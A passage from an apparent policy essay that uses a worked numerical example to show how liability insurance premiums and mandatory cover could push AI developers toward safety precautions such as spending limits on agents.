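Setting a premium that changes what a developer does takes much more precise evidence. Suppose an insurer covered the made-up developer's whole $2 trillion catastrophe and charged only the expected loss. The $4 billion precaution halves the risk, so it would save more in premiums than it costs only if the insurer put the yearly chance of catastrophe above 0.4%. If the insurer correctly estimated the chance at 1%, the discount would be $10 billion and the developer would take the precaution. If it estimated 0.1%, the discount would be $1 billion and the developer would refuse. With a policy limit of $300 million,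 even a correct estimate would lead to a discount of only $1.5 million.

An insurer can work with weaker evidence if developers can't legally operate without its cover. It can then refuse to insure a developer that lets an agent control payment systems without a spending limit, even if it doesn't know whether the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1% or 1%.
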